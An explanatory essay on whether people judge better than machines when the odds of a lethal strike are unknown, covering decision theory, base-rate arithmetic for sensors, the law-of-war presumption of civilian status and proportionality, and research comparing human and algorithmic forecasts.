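# Human and machine judgement under severe uncertainty, and meaningful human control over lethal force

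## What is being compared, and what is severe uncertainty?

Armed forces use software to find targets, to rank them and, in some weapons, to attack them. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people control such uses of force in substance and not only in form. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about what it requires and why it should be required. War is full of situations in which nobody knows the odds, and one common argument for human control is that people handle these situations better than machines do, so a person should decide whenever a weapon may kill. Testing that argument requires specifying which machines it covers, what the people do, and what it means not to know the odds.

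### The machines and the people over them

The simplest machine at issue is an image classifier, a program that engineers train on labelled pictures until it can sort new ones. Given a frame from a drone's camera, it returns a category, such as "truck" or "armed person", with a score. Target-ranking software combines many such outputs with radar tracks, intercepted messages and informants' reports, then ranks the possible targets. Such software is a decision-support system when it leaves approval to a person.

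The boundary can depend on how an army sets the product up. Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American arms company Anduril, merges feeds from drones, cameras and radars into one picture and filters them for the operator. Davidovic (2026) writes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that Lattice can also recommend sending a drone for a second look and pass orders to vehicles and weapons, some of them autonomous.

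The newest systems are language models, which produce and interpret text. Developers turn them into agents by adding tools, a memory and a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it and checks the result. Older systems could raise an alert only under conditions that someone had programmed. Davidovic imagines a commander telling an agent, in plain words, that one of several trucks may hold a hostage. The agent searches every feed, finds that three cameras caught a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothing, and returns a probability with its reasons. It is unclear how far armies have got with such agents, and Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice runs on a language model. But the US Defense Department made its intention clear in its AI strategy of January 2026, which foresees agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series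 of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says there is still no consensus on what the term means, even as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons. Planning has continued without that consensus. In December 2026 Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a dedicated command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

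People can stand in three relations to these systems, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. If an operator must approve each attack (a "human in the loop"), no attack takes place. If a supervisor watches and can stop an attack (a "human on the loop"), it goes ahead. If the person is absent after launch ("out of the loop"), they cannot intervene, and the commander has already decided which weapon to send, where, for how long and against what kinds of object.

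The same software can leave people with different degrees of control. An army could use one classifier in a system that needs a person's approval, in one that a person supervises, or in a munition that nobody can recall. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, treats lethality and degree of automation as separate dimensions. A supply system, for example, can run with nobody watching and harm no one. Human control matters most, and may be most fragile, where both lethality and automation are high.

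### Risk, ambiguity and severe uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why profits exist. A business that knows the odds of every loss can treat losses as a fixed cost, as an insurer does, and competition will then eliminate the profit. Any profit that remains must come from situations in which nobody knows the odds. Knight therefore distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. Reasoning is enough for a die, because six identical faces give each a one in six chance. For a fire, an insurer counts how many similar buildings burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few cases resemble this one, and must rely on an estimate. Knight called the measurable cases risk and the manufacturer's case uncertainty.

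The difference is one of degree, as Knight granted, because nothing is entirely unique and no two buildings are exactly alike. A naval gun that has fired at thousands of dummy missiles on a test range is near the insurer's end of the scale, while a drone crew watching a man dig beside a road in a town they have never seen is nearer the manufacturer's end.

Later theorists doubted that the distinction affected what anyone does. Frank Ramsey and the statistician L. J. Savage proposed inferring a person's probabilities from their bets. Someone only just willing to risk losing one dollar to gain two if an event happens treats its probability as one third, however unusual the event. If all the person's bets are consistent with one another, every uncertainty becomes a risk. Knight had partly conceded this himself. He thought that someone who knew only that an urn held red and black balls would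 have to bet as if the chances were equal.

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes choices that no set of probabilities fits. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather bet on Urn II. If their choices reflect probabilities, preferring Urn II for red implies that the probability of drawing red from Urn I is below one half, and preferring it for black implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

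A second urn example shows which axiom is at fault. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The table's last two columns give the average winnings of each bet, first if black and yellow are equally common and then under the least favourable mix.

| Bet | Red (30) | Black | Yellow | Average at an even split | Average at the worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
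| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33 | $33 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | $33 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | $67 | $33 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | $67 | $67 |

People commonly prefer I to II, and IV to III. But III and IV are I and II with $100 added for yellow, and adding the same prize to both options should not reverse a preference. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.

Ellsberg put these choices to colleagues as hypothetical questions and ran no controlled experiment. This was arguably the better method for his purpose, since he wanted to know whether careful people would stand by the pattern once they saw that it conflicted with the axioms. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage, violated them and stood by their choices.

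Ellsberg called the missing ingredient ambiguity, meaning that the information about the odds is too poor to give a person much confidence in any one estimate. Ambiguity can stay high even when information is plentiful, if the sources are unreliable or contradict each other, and one of his examples was the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. Many people respond with caution. In Ellsberg's summary, they act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, though they do not expect it. His rule for this behaviour averages the best-estimate value and the worst-case value, giving the first more weight the more a person trusts the estimate. With equal weights, and with dollars standing in for utility, the four bets score $33, $17, $50 and $67, which reproduces the common choices.

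People's caution about the urns does not make them better judges, because someone who prefers Urn II has no reason to expect to win more often. The rule is also simple arithmetic that a computer could follow as readily as a person, once somebody had supplied the range of probabilities and the weight.

People betting on Ellsberg's urns know the possible colours and what each pays. Planners dealing with climate or infrastructure often lack even that knowledge, and since the 1990s a literature has developed on what they call deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* lists three things that experts or stakeholders may not know or may not agree on: the model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, and how to value the outcomes. The DMDU Society, the field's professional association, adds that such decisions often unfold over time, in interaction with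 the system itself. In war, a commander may not know whether killing a militia's leader will weaken the militia or enrage it (the model), how likely it is that the leader is in the house (the probability), or how to weigh the leader's death against the neighbours' lives (the values). The decision also interacts with the system, because the militia will change its habits after the first strike. Severe uncertainty is another name for this condition, but the term also covers Ellsberg's urns, where only the probabilities are unknown.

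### Prediction and judgement

Disagreeing over values is different from not knowing the facts, and economists who study AI have built a theory on this difference. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines prediction as using known information to generate new information, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. It defines judgement as working out what each action would be worth in each possible state of the world, such as how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer or to pay a thief.

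Their basic model shows why the first is useless without the second. There are two possible states, with probabilities μ and 1 − μ. A safe action always pays S. A risky action pays either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less, and the decision maker does not yet know which it pays in which state, only that the chance of R is v in each. In either state, then, the risky action has the same expected payoff; call it E, where E = vR + (1 − v)r. Weighting the two states by their probabilities gives

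μE + (1 − μ)E = E.

The probability μ no longer appears. In the case of lethal force, the risky action is firing and the safe one is holding fire. However reliably a classifier identifies a figure as armed, its output cannot help someone who has no idea whether shooting an armed figure in that situation is better or worse than waiting.

Once the values are settled, the decision depends on a prediction. Suppose that hitting a fighter is worth b, hitting a civilian is worth −c, and holding fire is worth zero. Firing then has the higher expected value only if the probability that the person is a fighter exceeds c/(b + c). If a civilian's death counts nine times as heavily as a fighter's, the threshold is 0.9. (The law of armed conflict does not leave commanders free to choose these numbers; the formula only shows where each one enters.) Now suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.95. If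 its makers tested such scores on thousands of similar scenes and found them accurate, the probability is above the threshold. But in a town unlike anything in the training images, which is a case of distribution shift, the true probability might be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95. Because that range extends both above and below 0.9, the formula no longer gives an answer, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give the lower probabilities.

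"Judgement" therefore covers two abilities that are easily confused. The first is forming opinions about what will happen, which is what Knight meant when he tied uncertainty to the exercise of judgement. Events can prove these opinions right or wrong, so researchers can score people and machines against each other. Knight also thought people had a deep-seated belief in their own luck, strongest where the outcome depended on their own judgement. The second ability is deciding how much a civilian's life weighs against a military gain. No later event shows which answer was correct, so there is no obvious way to score people against machines.

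Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than show, that machines lack judgement as they define it. They say in a footnote that, to the extent their results concern the comparative advantage of humans, only humans can judge. Their reason was that no AI of the time could work out people's values. Language-model agents cast doubt on that reason, because an agent that turns a commander's spoken aim into a ranked list of sub-goals is already choosing what matters more.

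### The argument in four steps

Laid out, the case for human decision from human competence runs like this:

1. Targeting decisions are often made under severe uncertainty.
2. People judge better than machines under severe uncertainty.
3. A person placed over a machine brings that better judgement to bear on its decisions.
4. So a person must decide on lethal force.

The first premise is a claim about war, and the evidence for it is what commanders and crews knew when they struck and how often they turned out to be wrong. The word "often" limits the premise. If some targeting decisions are more like the naval gun's than the drone crew's, the argument supports a human decision only in the other cases, but its conclusion is about lethal force in general.

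The best evidence for the second premise is a direct contest in which people and machines face the same cases, preferably new ones. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, state the premise in its most careful form. They sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether someone can specify the goal in advance. Machines do well at logistics, which meets both conditions. People have the advantage in strategy and command, which meet neither, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect poor data and difficult judgement to be usual in military operations. They argue from economic theory and military history, without a head-to-head test, and they wrote before language models were in wide use. The second premise also requires people to be better than machines at judgement, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay use the term "comparative advantage". In economics, people can have a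 comparative advantage in judgement even if machines are better at it, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than in other tasks.

The third premise compares a machine supervised by a person with the same machine alone. It can be false even if the second premise is true, because a person with good judgement may defer to the machine, overrule it in the wrong cases, or have too little information to judge. Experiments on how operators use advice and records of real operations are both relevant to this premise. Davidovic doubts it for language-model agents in particular, arguing that once an agent has chosen which sensors to consult, how to reconcile them and when the evidence is sufficient, there is little left for a person to judge, although the rules call for human judgement at that stage.

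If people are not more accurate than machines, whether someone can still defend human control depends on their reasons for supporting it. *Warfare* lists gaps in accountability and moral objections to machines taking human lives among the main concerns about autonomous weapons, and neither depends on people being more accurate. Someone who defends human control on those grounds could concede that a machine would make fewer mistakes and still insist that a person decide.

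## How uncertain is a decision to strike, and what does the law require in doubt?

The case for leaving strike decisions to humans begins with the claim that commanders often choose targets under severe uncertainty. The degree of uncertainty depends on the target and the stage of the decision. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes target selection as a narrowing process in which armed forces begin with a pool of candidates and apply military and legal criteria until someone approves a few for attack. NATO doctrine divides this process into six phases for planned strikes, but a simpler sequence is enough to show where uncertainty arises: detection, identification, estimating civilian harm, weighing that harm against the military advantage, approval and execution.

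### From detection to execution

The makers of a camera or radar used for detection know from testing how often it misses real targets and how often it raises false alarms, but those rates may not hold in a new place or against an enemy who is trying to fool it. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on decision-support systems by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that deceptive opponents can quickly make training data obsolete. Opponents can also tamper with a system's inputs and cause errors that its operators do not notice. A crew may also not know the base rate, which is the share of fighters among the people in the area.

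Identifying a target can require judging a person's intent. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, give the example of someone carrying a weapon towards an insurgent camp, who may belong to the group or may be armed because the area is lawless. Some armed groups deliberately make this harder by dressing and living like the civilians around them. Even complete knowledge of the facts might not settle whether the person is a lawful target, because lawyers disagree about who may be attacked. Schmitt and Schauss, like many states, hold that an attacker may target any member of an organised armed group. The ICRC limits this to members with a continuous combat function, which would make the group's clerk a civilian. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and lawyers also dispute when that period begins and ends.

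Part of the estimate of civilian harm is an engineering calculation. The US method takes account of the weapon, the distance from the blast, the population density and the strength of the buildings. Past explosions are a fair guide to the effects of a blast, but not to who is in a particular house at the time of a strike. A family may have gone in before the drone arrived, and no camera will show them.

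Commanders weighing an attack also have to estimate what it will achieve. Killing an insurgent leader is usually meant to achieve something further, such as disrupting the group's command. Schmitt and Schauss point out that losing a leader would cripple some groups, while others would soon find an able successor. Destroying a communications centre achieves less if the enemy has a backup.

Whoever approves the strike has to rely on how other people, or software, handled the uncertainty. The ICRC describes decision-support systems that merge several analyses, each of which people used to take part in, into a single output. An officer might see only an 85% confidence rating that a vehicle is an enemy tank and a recommendation to use long-range artillery. The officer can then judge only whether to trust the system, and must do so without knowing what assumptions went into the 85%.

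Finally, a bus may pull up or the leader may leave between approval and impact. An autonomous weapon adds to this uncertainty, because the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, or where or when.

### Where the odds are largely known

Few of these unknowns arise when a ship defends itself against missiles. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980, finds, tracks and fires at incoming threats without an operator's input during the engagement. Its error rates can be measured on a test range. An enemy missile is a military objective by its nature, so nobody has to work out its legal status, and at sea few civilians are usually nearby. Saving the ship is clearly worth the ammunition. The remaining uncertainty is mostly risk in the narrow sense, such as the chance that the gun will miss.

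According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces typically use autonomous weapons this way today, against missiles, radars and warships, with civilians mostly absent and an operator nearly always able to step in. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who think such weapons cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets misunderstand the legal rule and overlook how armed forces develop and deploy them. That reply is fair for missile defence but weaker for the uses that worry the ICRC, which sees armed forces loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and against what. A house is a military objective only because of how someone uses it or intends to use it, and a person's status can change shortly before a strike. Telling lawful from unlawful targets would be harder even for the naval gun if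 it were used beside a busy air route.

### One sensor, two crowds

A small calculation shows the difference between risk and severe uncertainty. Suppose a sensor flags 95% of fighters and 5% of civilians, and a crew uses it on 1,000 men. If 20 are fighters, it flags 19 of them and 49 of the 980 civilians. If 200 are fighters, it flags 190 of them and 40 of the 800 civilians. The sensor is equally accurate in both crowds, but about 28% of the flagged men are fighters in the first and about 83% in the second.

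Whether to strike a flagged man also depends on the gain from striking a fighter, *B* (including any harm the fighter would otherwise have done), and the harm of striking a civilian, *C*. The threshold is the same as for the image classifier, so the probability that the man is a fighter must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *C* is four times *B*, the threshold is 80%. The last column of the table uses these values and counts holding fire as zero.

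| Fighters among 1,000 men | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flagged man is a fighter | Average value of striking him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% | −2.6*B* |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% | +0.1*B* |
| 20 or 200, equally likely | 104.5 (average) | 44.5 (average) | 70% | −0.5*B* |

The base rate affects which choice is better in expectation only when *C* is between about 0.4 times *B* and 4.75 times *B*. Below that range, striking has the higher expected value in both crowds, and above it, holding fire does. Within the range, someone who does not know which crowd this is cannot tell from the sensor's accuracy alone which choice has the higher expected value.

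The crew could assume a prior, which is a probability for each base rate before looking at the evidence. Treating the two crowds as equally likely gives a 70% chance that the flagged person is a fighter, so the crew should hold fire. (The figure is closer to 83% than to 28% because a flag is more likely in the crowd with more fighters.) To favour a strike, the crew would have to be about 86% sure beforehand that there were 200 fighters. If nobody has measured the base rate, the prior is a guess, and the recommendation is no more reliable than that guess.

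Worst-case reasoning avoids the guess by comparing the lowest value of each option. Striking could be worth −2.6*B* and holding fire is worth zero, so the crew should hold fire even if they think the first crowd very unlikely. The rule would favour striking if *B* were three times *C*, because a spared fighter might bomb a market, since striking would then have a positive value in both crowds.

If the sensor works as it did in testing, it will flag about 68 men in one crowd and 230 in the other, so a crew that has scanned everyone can tell the crowds apart by counting flags. Distribution shift undermines this inference. Suppose there are 20 fighters, but many local men carry tools that look like rifles, and the sensor flags 19 of the fighters and 211 of the 980 civilians. The total is again 230, but only 8% of the flagged men are fighters.

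A second look is more useful, provided its errors are unrelated to those of the first. A second camera that makes the same mistake as the first, such as taking a shovel for a rifle, would add nothing. But if an independent sensor with the same error rates also flags the man, the chance that he is a fighter rises to 88% in the first crowd and 99% in the second. Both are above the threshold, so the crew no longer needs to know the base rate.

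These figures complicate a proposal in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021) by DeWees, Umphres and Tung, three US Air Force officers. The officers divide a decision to attack into four steps: listing the options, listing the possible results, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each is worth. They would give the first three mainly to machines and reserve the fourth for people. They compare probability to long division, and think people should make only marginal corrections to a machine's estimates when its training data are unrepresentative. This approach suits the Phalanx, but in the example, correcting the base rate moves the estimate from 83% to 28%, which is much more than a marginal correction.

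### How much doubt bars an attack

The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It has 177 parties, but *Sources, Scope and Application of the Law on Legitimate Targets* lists Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States among the states that are not parties. Many of the treaty's rules still bind those states as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory.

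Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, that person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) requires an attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that the enemy is not using houses, schools, places of worship or other normally civilian objects for military action.

Hardly anyone reads Article 50(1) literally. Read that way, it would forbid striking a flagged man even in the crowd with 200 fighters, where about one flagged man in six is a civilian. In *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), published on West Point's law-of-war blog Articles of War, Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan reviewed the positions of states and scholars. They found general agreement that an attacker does not need "absolute conviction", but little agreement beyond that. Schmitt and Schauss, however, found no opposition to the principle that an attacker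 needs more than speculation.

The treaty's drafters did not settle the cases in between. They rejected an Australian amendment that would have protected people until an attacker had established their status, and another from Belgium and Britain that would have protected them until there were reasonable grounds to expect a hostile act. Britain later said that the rule applies only where there is "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Under Norway's military manual, commanders weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare bases the test on whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back.

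Until July 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The revised text tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, added in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (Articles of War, 2023) that commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments of what they knew. In the example, the revised rule is roughly like assuming that the crowd is the one with 20 fighters until there is evidence that it is the other.

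Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, two West Point law professors, objected in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the new wording goes further than the treaty. The Protocol's presumption of civilian status applies only once there is doubt, whereas the revised manual makes it the starting point for every decision. They asked whether soldiers would now hesitate when they should fire. Earlier editions of the manual had similarly argued that enemies would exploit a presumption by hiding among civilians. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan accept that defenders can abuse the rule, but worry more about attackers applying it too narrowly. In a city at war, many people who own a gun, or who run when they see soldiers, are civilians.

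Scholars have tried to define the required certainty more exactly. Geoffrey Corn borrows from American law on police searches, where a more intrusive search needs stronger evidence. As Schmitt and Schauss describe his scheme, reasonable suspicion is enough to attack conventional enemy forces, but a civilian who appears to have joined the fighting can be attacked only if he is more likely than not a lawful target. If the flagged man belongs in that second category, he meets the standard in one crowd but not in the other.

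Adil Haque sets a stricter standard, under which the evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not, and must also be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. The second condition is close to Ellsberg's concern with ambiguity. A crew that arrived at 70% by assuming the two crowds were equally likely has very little evidence for that number, and under Haque's test they would probably have to suspend judgement. Above this minimum, Haque requires more certainty as the target's military value falls.

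Schmitt and Schauss would allow an attack when the value of the desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability. The effect is achieved only if the attacker has identified the target correctly, the weapon kills him, and his death has the intended result. If the weapon is as likely to kill the target when he is a civilian as when he is a fighter, that probability cancels out. The inequality then reduces to the strike threshold, except that *B* is now the value of the effect multiplied by the chance that the death brings it about. With *C* at four times the value of the effect and an even chance that the death achieves it, the threshold rises from 80% to 89%, and even the flagged man in the second crowd is not likely enough to be a fighter to meet it.

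For a valuable target, the same formula can be very permissive. If the gain were three times the harm, the threshold would be 25%, and an attacker could strike the flagged men in the first crowd even though 72% of those men are civilians. Schmitt and Schauss rule out speculative attacks, but a 28% chance that a man is not a civilian, based on a tested sensor, is more than speculation. Little would seem to remain of the presumption of civilian status. They call their ideas tentative and do not want the formula applied mechanically.

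### The duty to check

Article 57 requires a commander to do more than choose between striking and holding fire. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, warn the population where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In the example, the duty to verify means that the crew must look again if that is feasible, whatever their views on priors. The ICRC doubts that a commander who relied solely on one decision-support system's output would have met this duty.

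It is less clear how the duty applies once a commander has launched an autonomous weapon. The ICRC says commanders must satisfy themselves before activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, which is possible only with strict limits on its targets, area and time of operation. Sari argues that verification concerns the particular person or object under attack, so nobody can complete the duty until the weapon has identified one. The same then holds for the proportionality assessment, which has to come after verification. The disagreement has little practical effect for a gun that fires only at missiles, but it matters a great deal for a weapon that searches a town for armed men.

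### Proportionality and numbers

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the same circumstances from the information available at the time. A commander who made a reasonable estimate has not broken the rule just because more people died than expected. Researchers have run experiments with officers to study whether commanders agree on what is excessive.

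Schmitt and Schauss write this rule as a formula too. For each civilian or civilian object at risk, they multiply the value of what might be lost by the probability of losing it. They then compare the total with the military advantage, which they also discount by its probability. Even the discounting is controversial. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attack will kill ten civilians. Schmitt and Schauss would count this as one expected death. Most of the experts who drafted the Tallinn Manual, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, rejected this discounting. They held that harm is either speculative and counts for nothing, or expected and counts in full. The Harvard manual's experts counted only harm that is more likely than not, so they would not count the ten deaths.

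Some delegates at the conference that drafted the Protocol had a deeper objection, that civilian lives and military advantage have no common measure. Schmitt and Schauss agree that nobody can state these values exactly. DeWees and colleagues think commanders should state them anyway, because a machine cannot help with a trade-off that nobody has specified. In their example, a commander gives 1,000 points for destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and subtracts 500 for each fighter jet lost. She should be indifferent between sinking one carrier without losing any jets and sinking two carriers but losing two jets. If she is not, the points do not reflect her values and she should change them.

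This is a useful check on consistency, but a points total is not the legal test. Schmitt and Schauss, following the Harvard manual, treat harm as excessive only when it significantly outweighs the advantage, and nobody has fixed the ratio. An attack with a positive total can still be unlawful. If the commander could feasibly have used a smaller bomb that would have destroyed the same target with fewer civilian deaths, choosing the larger one breaches Article 57.

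## Why might people judge better than machines when the odds are unknown?

Some decisions to strike depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. The case for leaving these decisions to people assumes that people handle such uncertainty better than machines do. Economists, psychologists and management scholars have given reasons to think so, often with one kind of machine in mind, such as a flu-forecasting model or an image classifier. But for seventy years, other psychologists have found that simple formulas match or beat experts.

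### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, start from the economics of complements, which are goods people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Machine learning has likewise made prediction easier, so the demand for its complements, good data and judgement, should rise. In war both are often missing. Goldfarb and Lindsay think machines cannot supply the judgement, because it rests on political preferences and moral values, and they conclude that armies with more AI will depend more on people.

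An army needs fewer people to exercise judgement if someone can make the decision in advance. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's medical example, some diagnoses lead to a single treatment, so the software's developer can decide once for every patient. With diabetes or depression, the right treatment varies, so a doctor has to consider each patient. Similarly, if a commander can state exactly when to fire, a machine could apply that decision thousands of times. Otherwise somebody has to judge each case, and that may be a corporal who understands the local politics.

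The argument is weaker for lethal targeting than for some other military tasks. When Goldfarb and Lindsay classified these tasks in 2020, they gave people the advantage in strategy and command, but used targeting error as their example of "automation risk", their label for tasks with a clear goal and poor data. The label is fair, since a weapon with a precise goal and bad data may well kill the wrong people, but a person with the same goal and data may kill them too.

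Agrawal, Goldfarb and a third economist found in their model that prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement is not too difficult. If nobody can work out what killing a militia leader would achieve, a more reliable report that he is at home gives them little reason to keep trying to work it out. Rising demand for judgement also does not show that people are good at it. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves cite a large literature in political psychology on the obstacles to clear judgement.

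Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect an enemy facing good prediction software to change the problem that the software solves. Lindsay added in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI succeeds partly because of helpful institutions around it, which war may not provide. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that AI cannot reliably even complement commanders in understanding a strategic situation. It draws on John Boyd, an American military theorist who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In Boyd's account, people orient, or make sense of what they see, using their experience, culture and habits of mind.

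The article concedes that human decisions in the chaos of war are far from perfect, and claims only that people have "a sporting chance". This is a weak basis for preferring people to machines. Unpredictability makes both worse at forecasting, so a preference for people should rest on evidence that it affects them less, but the article relies on theory.

### Unstable worlds and distribution shift

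Gigerenzer (2023) offers evidence in *Psychological AI*. He distinguishes small worlds, where someone can list every possible state and consequence, from large worlds, where nobody can because the situation is ill-defined or changes unexpectedly. His stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. He thinks human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty and does so largely through simple rules of thumb.

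Gigerenzer's main case is Google Flu Trends, which estimated how many people were seeing a doctor about flu from what they typed into Google. The engineers tested 450 million algorithms on 50 million search terms and settled on 45 variables. They trained the system on data from 2003 to 2007, when flu peaked in winter. After swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, the system's estimates were too low for months. In response, the engineers raised the number of variables to about 160, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Gigerenzer and three colleagues compared Google's system with a rule that uses only last week's figure as its estimate for this week. Between 2007 and 2015, the rule's average error was 9%, compared with 20% for Google's system.

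Swine flu caused a distribution shift, meaning that new cases differed from past ones. Engineers train a program by adjusting it until its average error on past cases is small, but this does not guarantee a small error on cases that differ from these. The program's confidence scores also come from the past cases, so they can stay high while its accuracy collapses.

Some shifts are easier to repair than others. A flag from the sensor in the earlier example multiplies the odds that a man is a fighter by 95/5, the ratio of its hit rate to its false-alarm rate:

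odds after a flag = odds before the flag × 19.

If the crew moves to a district with fewer fighters, the multiplier of 19 still holds, and anyone who learns the new share of fighters can correct the estimate. But if the sensor mistakes local men's tools for rifles, the multiplier falls, to about 4.4 in the earlier example. To find this out, the crew would need new cases from that district in which someone had checked who the flagged men were.

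None of this shows that people do better than machines. The rule that beat Google is itself an algorithm. In another of Gigerenzer's examples, researchers used 165,000 American criminal cases to try to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Their score gives up to three points for youth and up to three for earlier failures to appear. It predicted as well as complex models that used all 64 available facts, and better than the judges.

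Complex models also sometimes beat simple rules in unstable conditions. The last-week rule was hard to beat for flu forecasts one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three or four weeks. Google's estimates were also useful. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* describes using them in a forecasting competition to fill in the latest weeks, for which official figures were not yet out.

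Distribution shift affects people too. A crew that learned in one country that men gathering at dusk can signal an ambush may wrongly expect an ambush in another country, where men gather at dusk for other reasons.

In one of Gigerenzer's thought experiments, though, the person clearly judges better. Among hundreds of local children, a dozen have fallen out of trees and only one has had an accident in the river. Yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child there. Even with that death counted, the river looks safer than the trees, yet any sensible parent would keep their child out of the water. Gigerenzer takes this as a case where relying on recent events works. But the parent also knows that crocodiles attack people and that this one is probably still there.

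### Theories that run ahead of the data

This kind of causal knowledge is central to Felin and Holweg's *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They argue that AI predicts from past data, which cannot contain anything truly new. People can form a theory that goes beyond the evidence, or even against it, and then run experiments that produce the missing evidence. Felin and Holweg would therefore give routine decisions to machines and keep the rare, momentous and uncertain ones for people.

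One example is the invention of the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued from data on birds that people would never fly, since no bird above 50 pounds could. Lord Kelvin had no faith in flight either, and a string of failures and deaths seemed to prove the sceptics right. The Wright brothers studied why each attempt had failed. They split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes, which gave them data nobody else had. A drone crew can also gather new data, on a smaller scale. If they cannot tell whether some men are burying a bomb or mending a pipe, they can fly the drone low and see how the men react.

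But LeConte and Kelvin were people too, so the story shows that people can be as bound to past data as any machine. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case in which the unlikely belief turned out to be true, and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether such a belief is foresight or delusion. This is a serious problem for targeting, because an officer who is sure that a convoy is hostile, and explains away each sign that it is not, is also holding a theory against the evidence. Unlike the Wrights, who could use a wind tunnel, he may have no way to test his theory before he fires.

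In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested whether language models can judge new ventures. They used 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after the models' training ended. Each model read anonymous summaries of every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which project would raise more. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the best investor, 56% for the managers' combined ranking and 50% expected from guessing.

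With only 30 projects, the model's lead over the best investor falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.063). Also, unlike the first aeroplane, a new gadget on Kickstarter resembles thousands of earlier ones. The result is evidence that models can predict new events, though larger forecasting contests test this more thoroughly. It provides little evidence about whether models can come up with a theory like the Wrights'.

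### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described a narrower human advantage, which even enthusiasts for formulas accept. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% accuracy whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay home. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare. In a targeting decision, the equivalent might be a patrol leader's knowledge that the armed man on the roof is a watchman the patrol hired yesterday.

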